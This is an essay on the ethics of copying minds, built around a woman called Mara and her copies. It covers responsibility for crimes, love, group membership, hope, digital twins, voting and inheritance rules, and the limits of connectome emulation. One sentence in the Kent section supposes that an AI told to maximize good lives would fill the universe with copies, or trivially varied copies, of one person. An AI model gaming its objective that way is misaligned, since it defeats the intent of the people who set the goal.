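Several theories of identity support blaming every copy for a crime committed before the copying. On Lewis's view, all the people who later separate were already present when the crime took place. On stage theory, a person is a momentary stage, and she did something in the past if an earlier stage with the right link to her did it. Two copies can both have that link to the same earlier stage. Effingham (2022), in *Fission theories of Original Guilt*, calls the resulting principle Successor Responsibility and uses it to defend the doctrine of original guilt. If God split Adam into billions of people after he ate the forbidden fruit, everyone alive today could be guilty of eating it.

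Effingham also states the main opposing principle, that nobody is guilty of another agent's act unless they could have prevented it at some earlier time. Backup, Parfit's replica, made much the same objection to his life sentence. Lee holds that although the law can make one person liable for another's negligence, moral responsibility is personal. In contrast, *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that people can be responsible for acts they did not perform.

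Relation R, which Parfit thought was what mattered in survival, may not settle the matter. Byrd argues in *The perfect murder* that anyone who accepts Parfit's view must also base responsibility on Relation R, and that holding both views seems to lead to a contradiction.

The case for blaming copies depends partly on whether the original is still there. Pummer's argument assumes that each survivor would have been the killer if the other had died, so it doesn't apply on theories that rule this out. If Mara had committed a crime before a harmless scan, the woman who was scanned would be the obvious person to charge, and C could fairly say that the difference between them was more than a technicality. After a destructive scan, letting every copy go would leave nobody to punish. In *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, Noonan (2023) describes a society where people can split whenever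 they like and don't much mind ceasing to exist. A rule that only the doer deserves punishment would deter no one there, because wrongdoers could escape punishment by splitting.

Some reasons for imprisoning people don't depend on who did what. The physicist Sean Carroll would treat both a murderer and the murderer's exact copy as murderers. In *Who Are You?*, Carroll (2009) argues that any good reason for treating someone a certain way before teleportation should still apply afterwards. This is convincing when the reason is that the person is dangerous, because a faithful copy would be just as dangerous, but it is less convincing for retribution, which depends on history. Pummer's repentant killer is no longer dangerous, so preventing harm could not justify imprisoning his copies.

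Someone could also delete a copy's memories. Effingham imagines a criminal called Shannon who pays a surgeon to erase her memories and becomes "Shaz". He thinks it natural to hold Shaz responsible, but only after setting aside the theory that identity consists in psychological continuity. Locke, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, held that punishing someone for acts she couldn't remember would be no different from her "being created miserable". The theories on which an upload is most likely to count as the original person rely on memory and character, so they are also the most likely to imply that deleting the upload's memories would excuse her.

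Divergence may also reduce guilt over time. Parfit thought a convict might deserve less punishment if few psychological links still connected him to the man who committed the crime. In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson argue that blameworthiness can diminish over time, and that being the same person isn't enough to preserve it. So a copy who starts out fully blameworthy needn't stay that way, and D may lose her share of the blame sooner than C.

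The copies aren't responsible for each other's later crimes either. In another of Pummer's cases, a man about to divide plans for Lefty to rob a bank and for Righty to donate to charity, and both carry out the plan. If Righty deserves punishment, Pummer suggests, it is because he continues the man who formed the plan. He would deserve just as much if Lefty had backed out of the robbery.

### Loving a copy, and a copy's love

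In his 1970 essay *Are Persons Bodies?*, Bernard Williams imagined people reproduced from a prototype, so that one person-type could have many instances. Someone might then love the type and be content with any instance, or love one particular instance, with its own body and location. Williams thought that much of what we call loving a person would begin to break down in such a world, and that we should not undervalue how much love, as things are, depends on bodies.

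If Mara's daughter loved the type, she would lose nothing when one of the three women died, as long as another survived, but few daughters love their mothers that way.

Robert Nozick said that love is historical. People may fall in love with someone because of her qualities, but then they love *her*, and they wouldn't transfer that love to someone with the same or better qualities. Robert Kraut, in *Love De Re* (1986), compared love to a proper name, which keeps referring to the person who was given it and not to her exact double. Niko Kolodny (2003) proposed that this is because loving someone is partly valuing an ongoing relationship with her, and a double who has just turned up has no such relationship with you.

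These views all rule out loving a stranger in Mara's place just because she resembles Mara, but they don't so clearly rule out loving C. C remembers teaching the girl to swim, and the girl remembers the lessons. If their history together passes to C along with Mara's mental life, then Kolodny's account gives the girl a reason to love C. If sharing a history requires having been in the pool, the account gives her no reason yet. Philosophers who appeal to history still have to say what counts as sharing one.

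Parfit, who thought replication about as good as ordinary survival, was more permissive. On his view, if the original had died, there would be good reason to let one's love pass to her replica. One could do this and still love an individual rather than a type. If C and D lived apart for five years, someone who had spent those years with C would have no reason to accept D in her place. A critic can still say that the family should grieve for the woman who died, however kind the replica is to them. Parfit's view is easiest to accept after a destructive scan, when a daughter can either love the replica or have no mother. It is harder to accept for Mara's daughter, who already has a mother at home.

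A case from Shoemaker and Tobia suggests that love can continue without any of the psychology that a copy preserves. If your mother fell into a permanent vegetative state, you would still visit her, cry over her and perhaps talk to her. Shoemaker and Tobia think this is because she is the woman you owe your existence to and have shared much of your life with. Suppose the scan had left the original Mara in that state, while C woke up well. The girl might keep sitting by the hospital bed even though only C could talk to her about school.

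C still cares how the girl's life goes. If she comes to believe that the relationship belongs to the original, then on Kolodny's account she has lost her reason for loving the girl as a daughter, though she still has the feeling. Her position would be a little like that of a foster mother after the child has gone home. She could start a new relationship with the girl, perhaps as a kind of aunt. But C could lose her daughter's love through no fault of her own, while the original would have lost nothing.

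### Belonging to a people, a faith or a union

The philosopher Charles Mills listed seven criteria people use to decide someone's race, including ancestry, looks, culture, experience and how the person identifies. These can conflict even in ordinary lives. A similar list applies to other identity groups, and a copy meets some of the criteria much better than others.

Some groups require descent. Citizens of the Cherokee Nation, for example, must trace theirs to someone on a set of rolls drawn up around 1900. C has no parents unless Mara's count as hers. She comes from Mara, but not by birth, and a computer model of a brain needn't contain any DNA. The people who wrote such rules did not have scans in mind. A generous official might count C as family if the writers wanted to keep the group within certain families, but she wouldn't qualify if they meant biological ancestry.

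Shared history is harder to judge. Kwame Anthony Appiah criticised W. E. B. Du Bois for defining races partly by their common history, arguing that one must know who belongs to a group before one can know which history is the group's. The same problem arises for C. She remembers her teachers telling her off for speaking her own language, but whether that is part of *her* past depends on whether she takes over Mara's. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) discusses the ethics of using digital duplicates for Holocaust testimony. The difference between having a past and being able to recount it is especially serious there, because a duplicate that can tell a survivor's story was not there and so is not a survivor.

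Whether C has the right bodily traits depends on the body she is given. She could keep Mara's accent but not her face. A shopkeeper who was rude to Mara because of how she looked might be polite to a robot, or rude for other reasons. If members of the group feel close because they put up with the same treatment, C will no longer share all of that treatment.

Her best claim is that she speaks the language. This is an ability, so a faithful scan would preserve it, and a small language community might welcome another two fluent speakers. Lange uses "collective scarcity" to mean the limits groups face in maintaining their size, cohesion and function, and considers how digital duplicates might affect those limits. Copies would help most with size. But a thousand speakers with the same childhood memories would know the same songs and have the same gaps in their vocabulary.

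The union's rules determine who may join, so although C has a nurse's skills and Mara's commitment to the union, she isn't a member until the union recognises her as one. In some faiths, recognition depends on a past event. The Catholic Church baptises a person only once, so if Mara were a baptised Catholic, a priest might not know whether to baptise C. The Church already has a conditional form of baptism for doubtful cases, which begins "if you are not baptised".

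So C would probably count as a speaker of the language immediately. She could join the union if it admitted her, but she might never qualify for a group defined by birth. Being turned away might hurt her as much as it would hurt Mara.

### Hoping for the same place

On the standard account, hoping for something requires only wanting it and believing it is possible but not certain, so C wakes up with all of Mara's hopes.

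Adrienne Martin objects that hope takes more than a desire and a belief about the odds. Two cancer patients might have an equally strong desire for an experimental drug to work, and both give it a one per cent chance, yet only one of them might be full of hope. Martin argues that a hopeful person also sees the odds as good enough to let her treat the desire as a reason, for instance to make plans or to daydream. Victoria McGeer adds that hoping well means using one's own abilities up to their limits, and that people usually need others' support to do this.

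These extra ingredients are easier to lose than the desire. Suppose Mara's family tells C that she isn't invited to the graduation. C may still want to go and think the family could change their minds, so on the standard account she still hopes. On Martin's account, she has stopped hoping if she no longer treats going as something to plan for. On McGeer's account, the family has taken away part of what made the hope possible.

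Copying also complicates what Mara can hope for on Monday. Shoemaker and Tobia note that someone looking forward to seeing the Grand Canyon may care only that their own first-person perspective will be there. J. David Velleman argued that we think of a future self as "me" by picturing that person's experiences from the inside, in a way that connects with what the person will later remember. Mara can picture waking up in a robotic body, and C will remember having pictured it. But D and the woman who wakes up in the old body will remember it too, so it is unclear whose future Mara was picturing.

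Noonan has an answer based on Lewis's view. If several people share a body before the split, none of them can single herself out by thinking "I". Noonan says they can only think "we", which may mean all or some of them. So Mara's "I will see her graduate" would be a plural hope, though she had no way of knowing it.

Noonan uses this to answer Jacob Ross, who treated such a future as a kind of lottery. In one of Ross's cases, a man is about to split into two people, and a coin toss decides which will be tortured for nine years and which for ten. Ross says the man can expect nine and a half years. Noonan objects that there is no single man before the split who could have that expectation. If Noonan is right, Mara also can't reason that, with one nursing job among three women, she has a one-in-three chance of keeping it. One of the women will get the job, but nobody could pick her out before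 the scan.

Mark Johnston, by contrast, held that in fission it is indeterminate who is who, and that such cases have no bearing on what we should value in the world as it is. *Johnston on fission* (2004) disputes his arguments for both claims. Even if Johnston was right, his second claim applies only to a world without copying.

Carroll shows how unsettled our reactions are with a thought experiment in which someone offers you $100 to be copied, after which one of the two of you, chosen at random, will be painlessly killed. He finds this puzzling, but thinks the choice would be much more straightforward if the painless killing were replaced with prolonged torture. It may be easier to fear that one of the two will suffer than to know what to think about one of them being gone.

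After the scan, the problem is practical, because all three women want Mara's job and her chair at the kitchen table. They may well come into conflict precisely because they want the same thing in Lewis's sense. Kant joked about King Francis I of France, who said he wanted whatever his brother Charles wanted when both wanted Milan. The women's general hopes don't conflict. If all three want a clean river, they can organise a clean-up together. Mara could reduce the trouble by deciding before the scan that she hopes *one of us* will keep the job, but C might not still be content with that after losing it.

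### What digital twins can take over

Some people already use software in place of absent relatives. *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) mentions Sun Kai, who talks every day with an AI avatar of his dead mother. Ethicists call such avatars digital twins, digital duplicates or doppelgängers, meaning software built to answer or act as a particular person would. They are usually built from a person's data rather than from a brain scan, but they raise some of the same questions as copied minds.

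In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm ask whether being easy to duplicate makes a person less valuable. They distinguish instrumental scarcity from intrinsic scarcity. A person is instrumentally scarce because she can only serve so many purposes at once, and a digital twin could ease that scarcity by answering her students or customers. She is intrinsically scarce because her identity and experiences are hers alone. They write that "your twin could not replace you" if you died, even if the two of you were conjoined and your twin had seen nearly everything you had.

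Björn Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, argues that nothing supports the claim that partial duplicates make the real person less valuable. Nyholm (2024) replied to Lundgren and other critics in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*. Miyahara and Shimizu, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, raise a narrower worry about "functional scarcity", in which a rare talent loses value once others can clone it. This would be a real concern for Mara if she were the only nurse in town who could do a certain procedure, but cloning her skill needn't make her any less precious to her daughter.

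In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) consider whether digital twins could ease the limits on how many relationships one person can keep up and how deep they can be. A digital twin could help with the number, for example by chatting with a lonely grandparent between video calls, but they think it would do little directly for depth. If someone's twin took over a friendship, the friend would be talking to an imitation, and the person it imitates might not even know what the two had said.

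For Voinea and colleagues, a relationship has value in itself only if both people consciously experience it together. A digital twin almost certainly fails that test because it isn't conscious. C might pass it from Tuesday onwards, if emulations can be conscious, but Eve would still have a reason to miss her old friend, since C wasn't there for the earlier years. Three Maras could visit her brother three times as often, but he would have to divide his attention among three sisters.

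Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2025), ask whether a digital twin could extend a *person* after the body dies. They argue that it could achieve some of the aims for which people want a longer life. Their argument relies on distinguishing goals that one has to experience from goals that one doesn't. A dead parent can't enjoy a child's piano recital through a digital twin, but the twin might finish the letter of advice that the parent meant the child to read at eighteen. In the terms used for Mara's hopes, software might bring about "that she has the letter" but not "that I see her play".

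Several replies question how much this achieves. Christos Lazaridis, in *Digital Doppelgängers* (2025), accepts that a digital twin may help with certain aims, such as a writer's, but says twins will matter when they are conscious. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) argues that using a digital twin to leave a legacy or maintain a relationship can defeat the purpose. A child who finds out software wrote the end of the letter may feel it isn't from her parent. *Who Achieves What?* (2025) says that even the objective goods of a longer life have a subjective side, so it matters who achieves them. Matti Häyry and Amanda Sukenick go further, as their title, *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created* (2025), indicates.

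Other writers think the answer depends on what the digital twin is for. In *I Contain Multitudes*, D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski argue for several designs of doppelgänger rather than one. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) want people to treat digital duplicates as tools for particular contexts. The ethical concerns that matter most in medicine, for example, would differ from those that matter most in entertainment.

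The objection about authenticity would still apply to an emulation that could feel, even though the objection about consciousness would lose its force. If C finished the letter, she would mean every word and remember starting it, but the girl might still want to know which of them had written the last page.

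## Fair shares and votes when people can be copied

Mara's family could settle many of these matters by talking them over, but a town of strangers needs rules for dividing money and votes. The usual rules assume that one person can't become three overnight.

Fairness among copies could fail if copies stopped caring about it, or if they cared as much as ever but the old rules no longer worked. Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, expects copies to keep caring. Dearnaley argues that an accurate copy would have all the desires of a human being, so it would be as upset as anyone else if society made it a slave or a second-class citizen. But even if C were angry at having no vote, the town clerk would still have to decide how many votes to give C, D and Mara between them.

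### When rules of justice are useful

In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that we have rules of justice only because they are useful, and he imagined conditions that would make them useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property, just as nobody claims to own the air. If people cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves, they wouldn't need fences or promises. Hume also thought it was no crime for people to grab whatever would keep them alive after a shipwreck. Finally, he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and that they would own things only as long as we let them.

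The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls the conditions between these extremes the "circumstances of justice". Resources are moderately scarce, so people gain by cooperating but can never produce enough to satisfy everyone. People have their own plans for their lives and make conflicting claims. They are similar enough in strength that nobody can dominate the rest, and all are vulnerable to attack. Rawls thought that disputes about justice would not occur in an association of saints who all served one ideal.

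Cheap copying could create abundance and severe scarcity at the same time. Virtual houses and travel might cost almost nothing. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if people can keep making digital workers as long as it is profitable, wages could fall until they only just cover the cost of running one more, which may be far too little to feed a human being. A town could then have Hume's abundance in housing but a scarcity of electricity something like that of his shipwreck.

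Generosity might increase, but perhaps only within a family of copies. Hume described a perfectly generous neighbour as "a second self", and D is almost literally that to C. If they pooled their money and plans, they would need few rules between themselves, as Hume said of married couples. But they could have the same desires without caring about each other's, as their rivalry over one nursing job suggests. Even if copies cooperated as well as the closest twins, people outside the family would still need protection from them.

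Uploads could upset equality of power by being either stronger or weaker than other people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, calculate that an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would do about 17 minutes of thinking every second. Someone with a recent backup also has less to fear from being killed. But whoever owns the computer may be able to pause, copy or delete the person inside without anyone else knowing, which makes that person close to one of Hume's powerless creatures. Dearnaley argues that advanced societies can't safely keep an oppressed class, because a few angry people with technical skills can do enormous damage. One commenter replied that the owners could just switch off the troublemakers.

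If Hume was right, who wins that argument determines whether copies have any claims of justice. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt Hume. Hume himself noted that Europeans had imagined they stood in this position towards American Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice in treating them.

Differences in speed also make it unclear what counts as equal treatment. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a four-year prison sentence for a fast upload means four calendar years, which could be millennia for the prisoner, or four years of the prisoner's own experience, which might take only a couple of calendar days. They suggest, without arguing for it, that experienced time should count wherever the length of an experience matters in itself.

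### Winning an election by copying

Suppose Mara's town has 1,000 voters, and they are about to vote on cleaning up the river. Only Otto, who owns the tannery upstream, is against it. Before polling day he makes 1,001 copies of himself. Otto's side now wins by 1,002 votes to 999, although nobody has changed their mind about the river.

The town could give every mind one vote, make each original share one vote with all their copies, or weight votes by how fast each mind runs. The results differ a good deal:

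| Rule | Against the clean-up | For it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1,002 | 999 |
| One vote per lineage | 1 | 999 |
| Weighted by speed, copies at human speed | 1,002 | 999 |
| Weighted by speed, copies at a thousandth of human speed | About 2 | 999 |
| Weighted by speed, a single copy at 1,000 times human speed | 1,001 | 999 |

The main attraction of one vote per mind is that it treats each copy as a full citizen, since each has to live under the result. But a billionaire could make a million duplicates just before an election, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines in *New in Draft*. The obvious fix is to make new copies wait before they can vote. Eighteen years seems too long for people who are already adults, and seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, might only delay the chaos for a few elections. Limiting everyone to one copy a year would still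 let the population double annually, growing about a thousandfold in a decade.

In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum Less Wrong about democracy among emulations, someone suggested giving copies the vote once they had diverged from the original. Another commenter answered that people could design copies not to diverge, and a third thought any required percentage of difference would be too easy to fake. A waiting period before copies could vote would at least stop Otto from making copies just before an election and merging with them afterwards.

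### Sharing one vote

Dearnaley proposes counting the original biological people. Someone who uploads destructively passes their one vote to the upload. If the upload then makes copies, or if the original survives, they all share that vote. Otto gains nothing by copying himself, and nobody has to measure how far the copies have diverged. Dearnaley considers this the only good solution that fits the human sense of fairness.

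It leaves open how to divide the vote. Say Mara, C and D start with a third each, and D later makes 97 copies of herself. If all 100 women share equally, C's share drops from a third to a hundredth because of something D did, while D and her copies hold 98 of the 100 shares. One contributor to the forum discussion proposed a better rule, under which each person who makes copies divides only her own share. C then keeps her third, and D and her copies get 1/294 of the vote each.

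The rule looks much worse after a few decades. By then C might have emigrated and returned, raised a family, and come to disagree with Mara about most things. She would pay a whole person's taxes but still have only a third of a vote. Two sisters who grew up in the same house don't share a vote, however similar their politics. Schwitzgebel also imagines duplicates who split twenty years ago and have led almost identical lives since. Each may have a spouse who loves that duplicate and not the other, so the two have become separate in a way a personality test wouldn't detect.

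Dearnaley's proposal also covers more than voting, because the copies would share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. A vote can be split into thirds, but it is hard to see how a right not to be tortured could be. And if moral worth is shared, an ambulance crew should presumably give C's life a third of the weight they would give the life of someone who had never been copied.

So sharing a vote is a good rule only in the first years after copying. A copy's share could grow to a full vote over about eighteen years, which is roughly what happens when people have children and teach them their values. Otto could still win an election by copying himself far enough in advance, so the town would also need to limit copying.

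### Weighting votes by speed

The case for weighting votes by speed is that a mind running ten times as fast as a human experiences a four-year term of office as forty years. Weighting would also stop people from gaining votes cheaply by running many slow copies of themselves. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Otto could therefore run 1,001 copies at a thousandth of human speed for about the price of one at normal speed. A 24-hour polling day would seem to last 86 seconds to them, which is still enough time to vote. If every mind had one vote, the copies could win him the election, but with weighting they would have about one vote between them.

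But if faster minds get more votes and money buys speed, the rich can pay for influence, as another forum contributor noted. Otto needs only one copy running at 1,000 times human speed, while the biological Mara can't speed up at any price. Schwitzgebel adds the problem of minds that can pause or change speed at will, so officials would have to average speeds over the whole term instead of checking them on polling day.

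One forum proposal avoids counting minds by having each one contribute some of its memories to a composite representative, with duplicate memories merged. Otto's copies would add very little because they remember the same life, while C would add more with every year she lived apart from Mara. This is an ingenious way to give more weight to copies that have diverged, but it isn't obvious that the composite would do what anyone wanted.

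### Who inherits

Hume thought property should pass to children and relations because this encourages people to work. Suppose Mara's mother leaves $90,000 to her children in equal shares. Before the scan, Mara and her brother would have received $45,000 each. If C and D count as two more children, everyone gets $22,500, and the brother loses half his inheritance because his sister was copied. If the money is divided by branch, as many wills already do for grandchildren, he keeps his $45,000 and the three women get $15,000 each. That seems clearly better, and it removes any incentive to make copies while a parent is dying.

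Dividing property between an original and her copies is harder. Chalmers thought it natural for a surviving original to keep her possessions, but Schwitzgebel thinks a new duplicate should probably get half the money. This would discourage people from making penniless duplicates to do their housework. One person on the forum went further, proposing to transfer all of an illegal copier's property and rights to the copy. Someone replied that if the copier made 100 copies before the police arrived, a hundredth of the property might not be enough for any of them to live on.

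Backups also complicate inheritance, which depends on death being permanent. If Mara dies and the clinic restores her from a backup a year later, she may want her house back. Her daughter could never count on an inheritance if she had to return the house, but the restored Mara would have nothing if her daughter kept it.

### Claims stronger than human ones

Otto's copies could also apply for benefits. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income paid equally to humans and digital minds. If digital minds multiply quickly, the payment has to shrink until humans can't live on it. The government could instead aim for equal *benefit*, but then it would give most of the money to the minds that are cheapest to run, funding a year of a digital mind's life before a day of a human's.

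Shulman and Bostrom also argue that a digital mind could get far more out of resources than a human does. Robert Nozick imagined such a being and called it a "utility monster". *how robots and monsters might break* (2015) describes one that enjoys cookies so much that, if morality meant maximizing pleasure, we would have to give it all of ours. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" and list nine ways a digital mind could become one. Some apply mainly to minds that engineers design from scratch, such as a capacity for bliss beyond anything a human brain can produce. Others would apply to a plain copy of Mara. She could be cheaper to keep alive, she could run faster and so fit more life into each year, and she could multiply. A copy whom someone starts in the morning and deletes in the evening might have an especially strong claim to be helped, because she could have lived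 for decades.

Most people would reject the conclusion that humans should give up everything. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend it either, but they show that we can't easily avoid it by treating digital minds as lesser beings. They endorse two principles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which together say that minds with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came into existence. We might owe different things to a mind very unlike ours, but whole brain emulations are very much like us.

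They look instead for rules we would accept for ourselves. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, most societies would soon restrict it. Parents might have to post a bond to cover each child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. And if people could copy themselves, a constitution might require them to share their voting power with their copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds would therefore not be prejudice.

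Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, put forward further ideas, which they stress are tentative:

- Once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate the practice or modify one person, one vote.
- The law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though their moral status is the same as anyone else's, to remove the incentive for making them.
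- Closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, for example over a shared reputation.
- Existing humans should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources, perhaps 10%.

The second of these is hard on the copies, who didn't ask to exist. As an earlier safeguard, Bostrom had proposed in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001) that we should not create beings whom we expect to harm the interests of existing people. Under this principle, Otto should not make the copies, but it doesn't settle what the town owes 1,001 people who are already there.

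Shulman and Bostrom offer a compromise for dividing resources. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% and humans 0.01%, a strict utilitarian would find the result about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because a digital economy could be so rich. The deal would be hard to sustain once humans are a tiny, slow minority. One suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it, but copies of existing people would start with the originals' politics.

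### Many Alices or many people

So far each copy has counted as one more person whose life matters. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent questions this for copies whose lives are exactly alike. He imagines that Alice, Bob and others are 21 and terminally ill, with just enough time left to scan their brains. We can run the rest of Alice's life N times, or N different people's lives once each, in computers cut off from the world. The simulated surroundings are identical in every run of Alice's life, down to the random numbers, so each Alice does the same things and never learns of the others. Running N Alices would probably be cheaper, since it takes only one scan.

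If every good life has value V, N runs of Alice's life are worth N × V, and so are the lives of N different people. We should then choose whichever takes fewer resources. Kent finds this hard to accept. One possible view, "replication futility", is that further runs of Alice's life add nothing. A weaker view, "replication inferiority", is that they add less than different people's lives would. Kent also appeals to "cosmic justice": even if each Alice benefits as much as the first, it seems unfair to give her N lives when Bob could have had one. He sees no reason to care whether the lives run side by side or one after another.

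Bostrom and Shulman disagree with the stronger view and hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. Our intuitions about pain seem to support them. If a computer had already run an hour of Alice in agony, few of us would think that running it again would do no further harm.

Kent then argues that small differences can't matter much. If a second identical Alice adds nothing, a second Alice who once sees a slightly different shade of red can't add much more. Generalizing this requires a measure of how different two lives are, and a rule that very similar lives have nearly equal value. It also requires a way of valuing whole sets of lives, so that a set of near-duplicates is worth less than a varied one. Without such a rule, an AI told to maximize the number of good lives might fill the universe with copies of whichever person was easiest to run.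 If the rule excluded only exact duplicates, the AI would make trivially different versions of that person.

For living people, Kent recommends treating the distance between any two lives as infinite. He warns that arguments for a smaller distance could be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanize some disfavoured group. Otto's copies are a good test of that warning. They are very much alike on polling day, but because they share a town rather than living in a sealed simulation, their lives start to diverge at once. A neighbour who discounts them for being similar could discount the members of any close-knit sect for the same reason.

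Copies who interact with the world can also do things that one person can't. Kent notes, in discussing Parfit's cases, that two duplicates might fulfil two deeply held ambitions when their original couldn't have fulfilled both. Suppose Mara gave up a place at a music college to become a nurse. D could take up the place while Mara stays on the ward. Parfit allowed that someone might prefer division to ordinary survival for a reason like this, or because it doubles the years to be lived, but he still thought division was about as good as ordinary survival. Kent finds it surprising that Parfit never explained why he gave the doubling so little weight.

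This is a reason to value D's existence, at least if Mara's ambition was for music and not only for *her* playing it. It's a weaker reason to give D the college place. Another applicant may have only one life in which to study music, and Kent's point about cosmic justice seems to favour that applicant.

### Whether the old principles survive

Our ideas of justice may suit only creatures who have one body each and take years to raise. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* observes that human moral intuitions and theories developed without AI and might fail when applied to very strange minds. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, argues that utility monsters are a problem for theories that maximize total good, and that "fission-fusion monsters", who divide and merge at will, are a problem for theories of individual rights, which need stable persons who can be counted.

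Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that we shouldn't mistake "mid-level" principles for foundational ones. Two mid-level principles are that people may have as many children as they like and that society should feed children whose parents can't. Both work well for humans, but they conflict if an upload who wants the largest possible clan starts copying itself. We would then have to change one of the principles, but not our reasons for having them. Rawls makes a similar point about theories that prescribe different principles for different stages of society. He argues that a further principle must explain which principles apply at which stage, and that this further principle is the real theory.

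The reply works well for reproduction, because the example of the garden-waste reactor shows that we would restrict ourselves in the same way, but it works less well for votes. We believe that everyone who has to obey the laws should have an equal say in them, and that nobody should be able to buy a bigger say than their neighbours. These beliefs rarely conflict while people can't copy themselves. In Otto's town, the first belief gives his side 1,002 votes and the second gives it one, and nothing in our past practice shows which belief was more basic.

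Rawls's "veil of ignorance" doesn't settle it either, because the town must first decide how to count Otto. Rawls asks which principles people would agree on without knowing who they will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes a related version by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a single self-interested chooser who doesn't know their own identity picks whatever gives the best results on average. If the chooser could be any of the town's 2,001 minds, the chance of being an Otto is slightly better than even, and a rule that lets the Ottos win looks attractive. Sharing the vote looks better if the chooser could be any of the original 1,000 residents, since the chance of being Otto is then one in 1,000.

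## What social feeling depends on in the brain and body

Relatives, unions and courts would decide much of what C takes over from Mara, but how C reacts to Mara's brother's voice on Tuesday morning would depend on the scan. A faithful emulation would start with Mara's social drives, because it would respond to people as her brain did. But to make one, engineers would have to choose how much detail to copy without knowing which details made Mara fond of anyone.

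### What survives when the brain goes quiet

Heart surgeons come close to testing this when they repair the aorta, because they sometimes cool the patient to around 18°C and stop the circulation. Mark Stecker and colleagues (2001) studied 109 such patients and found that the EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, went flat at an average of about 18°C. The surgeons then operate, often for half an hour, before rewarming the patient.

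Percy and colleagues (2009) followed 29 of these patients who had mentally demanding jobs and found that they did as well afterwards as similar patients whose circulation had never stopped. Long interruptions are riskier. Reich and colleagues (1999) found worse memory in patients whose circulation had stopped for 25 minutes or more. Neither study measured affection, but if patients routinely stopped caring about their spouses, someone would presumably have reported it.

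So the clinic doesn't need to record what Mara's neurons were doing at the moment of the scan, because her attachments can survive in the lasting structure of her brain when all activity stops. But that structure includes more than the wiring between neurons. A cooled patient also keeps every receptor and protein in place, and wakes up in the same body.

### How far wiring goes

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. It omits, among other things, the strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

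These omissions matter even in a worm. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, but nobody has yet emulated its brain activity. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the researcher Davy Deng concludes that the wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information. Deng wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of whole worms as they behave. Zanichelli and colleagues write that no worm simulation includes neuropeptides, the small signalling proteins that neurons release, and that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

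Work on fruit flies has gone better. In September 2026 Google announced a map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) credits the map to the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and partners. Within two weeks people online had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that some relied on so much extra training that the connectome was irrelevant.

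In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) reported a more informative test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They ran a female fly's connectome as a network of 172,433 simplified neurons, with no training. Smells and looming objects in a simulated world drove its sensory neurons, and its motor neurons moved the legs of a simulated fly. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections, the fly reached only 18%. The particular connections therefore matter, and they can support some behaviour without tuning.

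The network's errors are more useful for thinking about attachments. In a living fly, a smell activates 5 to 10% of the cells in a region used to learn about smells. In the untrained network it activated 68% of them, and the most active cells were nearly the same for two different smells. Minnick and colleagues then trained the simulated flies to avoid a smell by weakening certain synapses, as dopamine does in a real fly. Before training, all 20 flies went to the source of the smell, and afterwards none did. But flies that had the same "punishment" with no smell present also turned away, so the avoidance didn't depend on pairing the smell with the punishment. When the researchers cut the output of one class of synapses to 15% of its original value, the flies learned to avoid a smell only if it had been paired with the punishment.

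Mara's love for her brother is also a learned response to one thing and not another. If her scan misread one class of synapses in a similar way, C might still be affectionate, but no fonder of her brother than of someone she barely knows. A fly's brain differs from a person's, but this sort of error is easy to miss on a map that otherwise looks complete. In the fly's case, the software that predicted each neuron's chemical type had also labelled two inhibitory cells as excitatory, and correcting that error alone didn't solve the problem.

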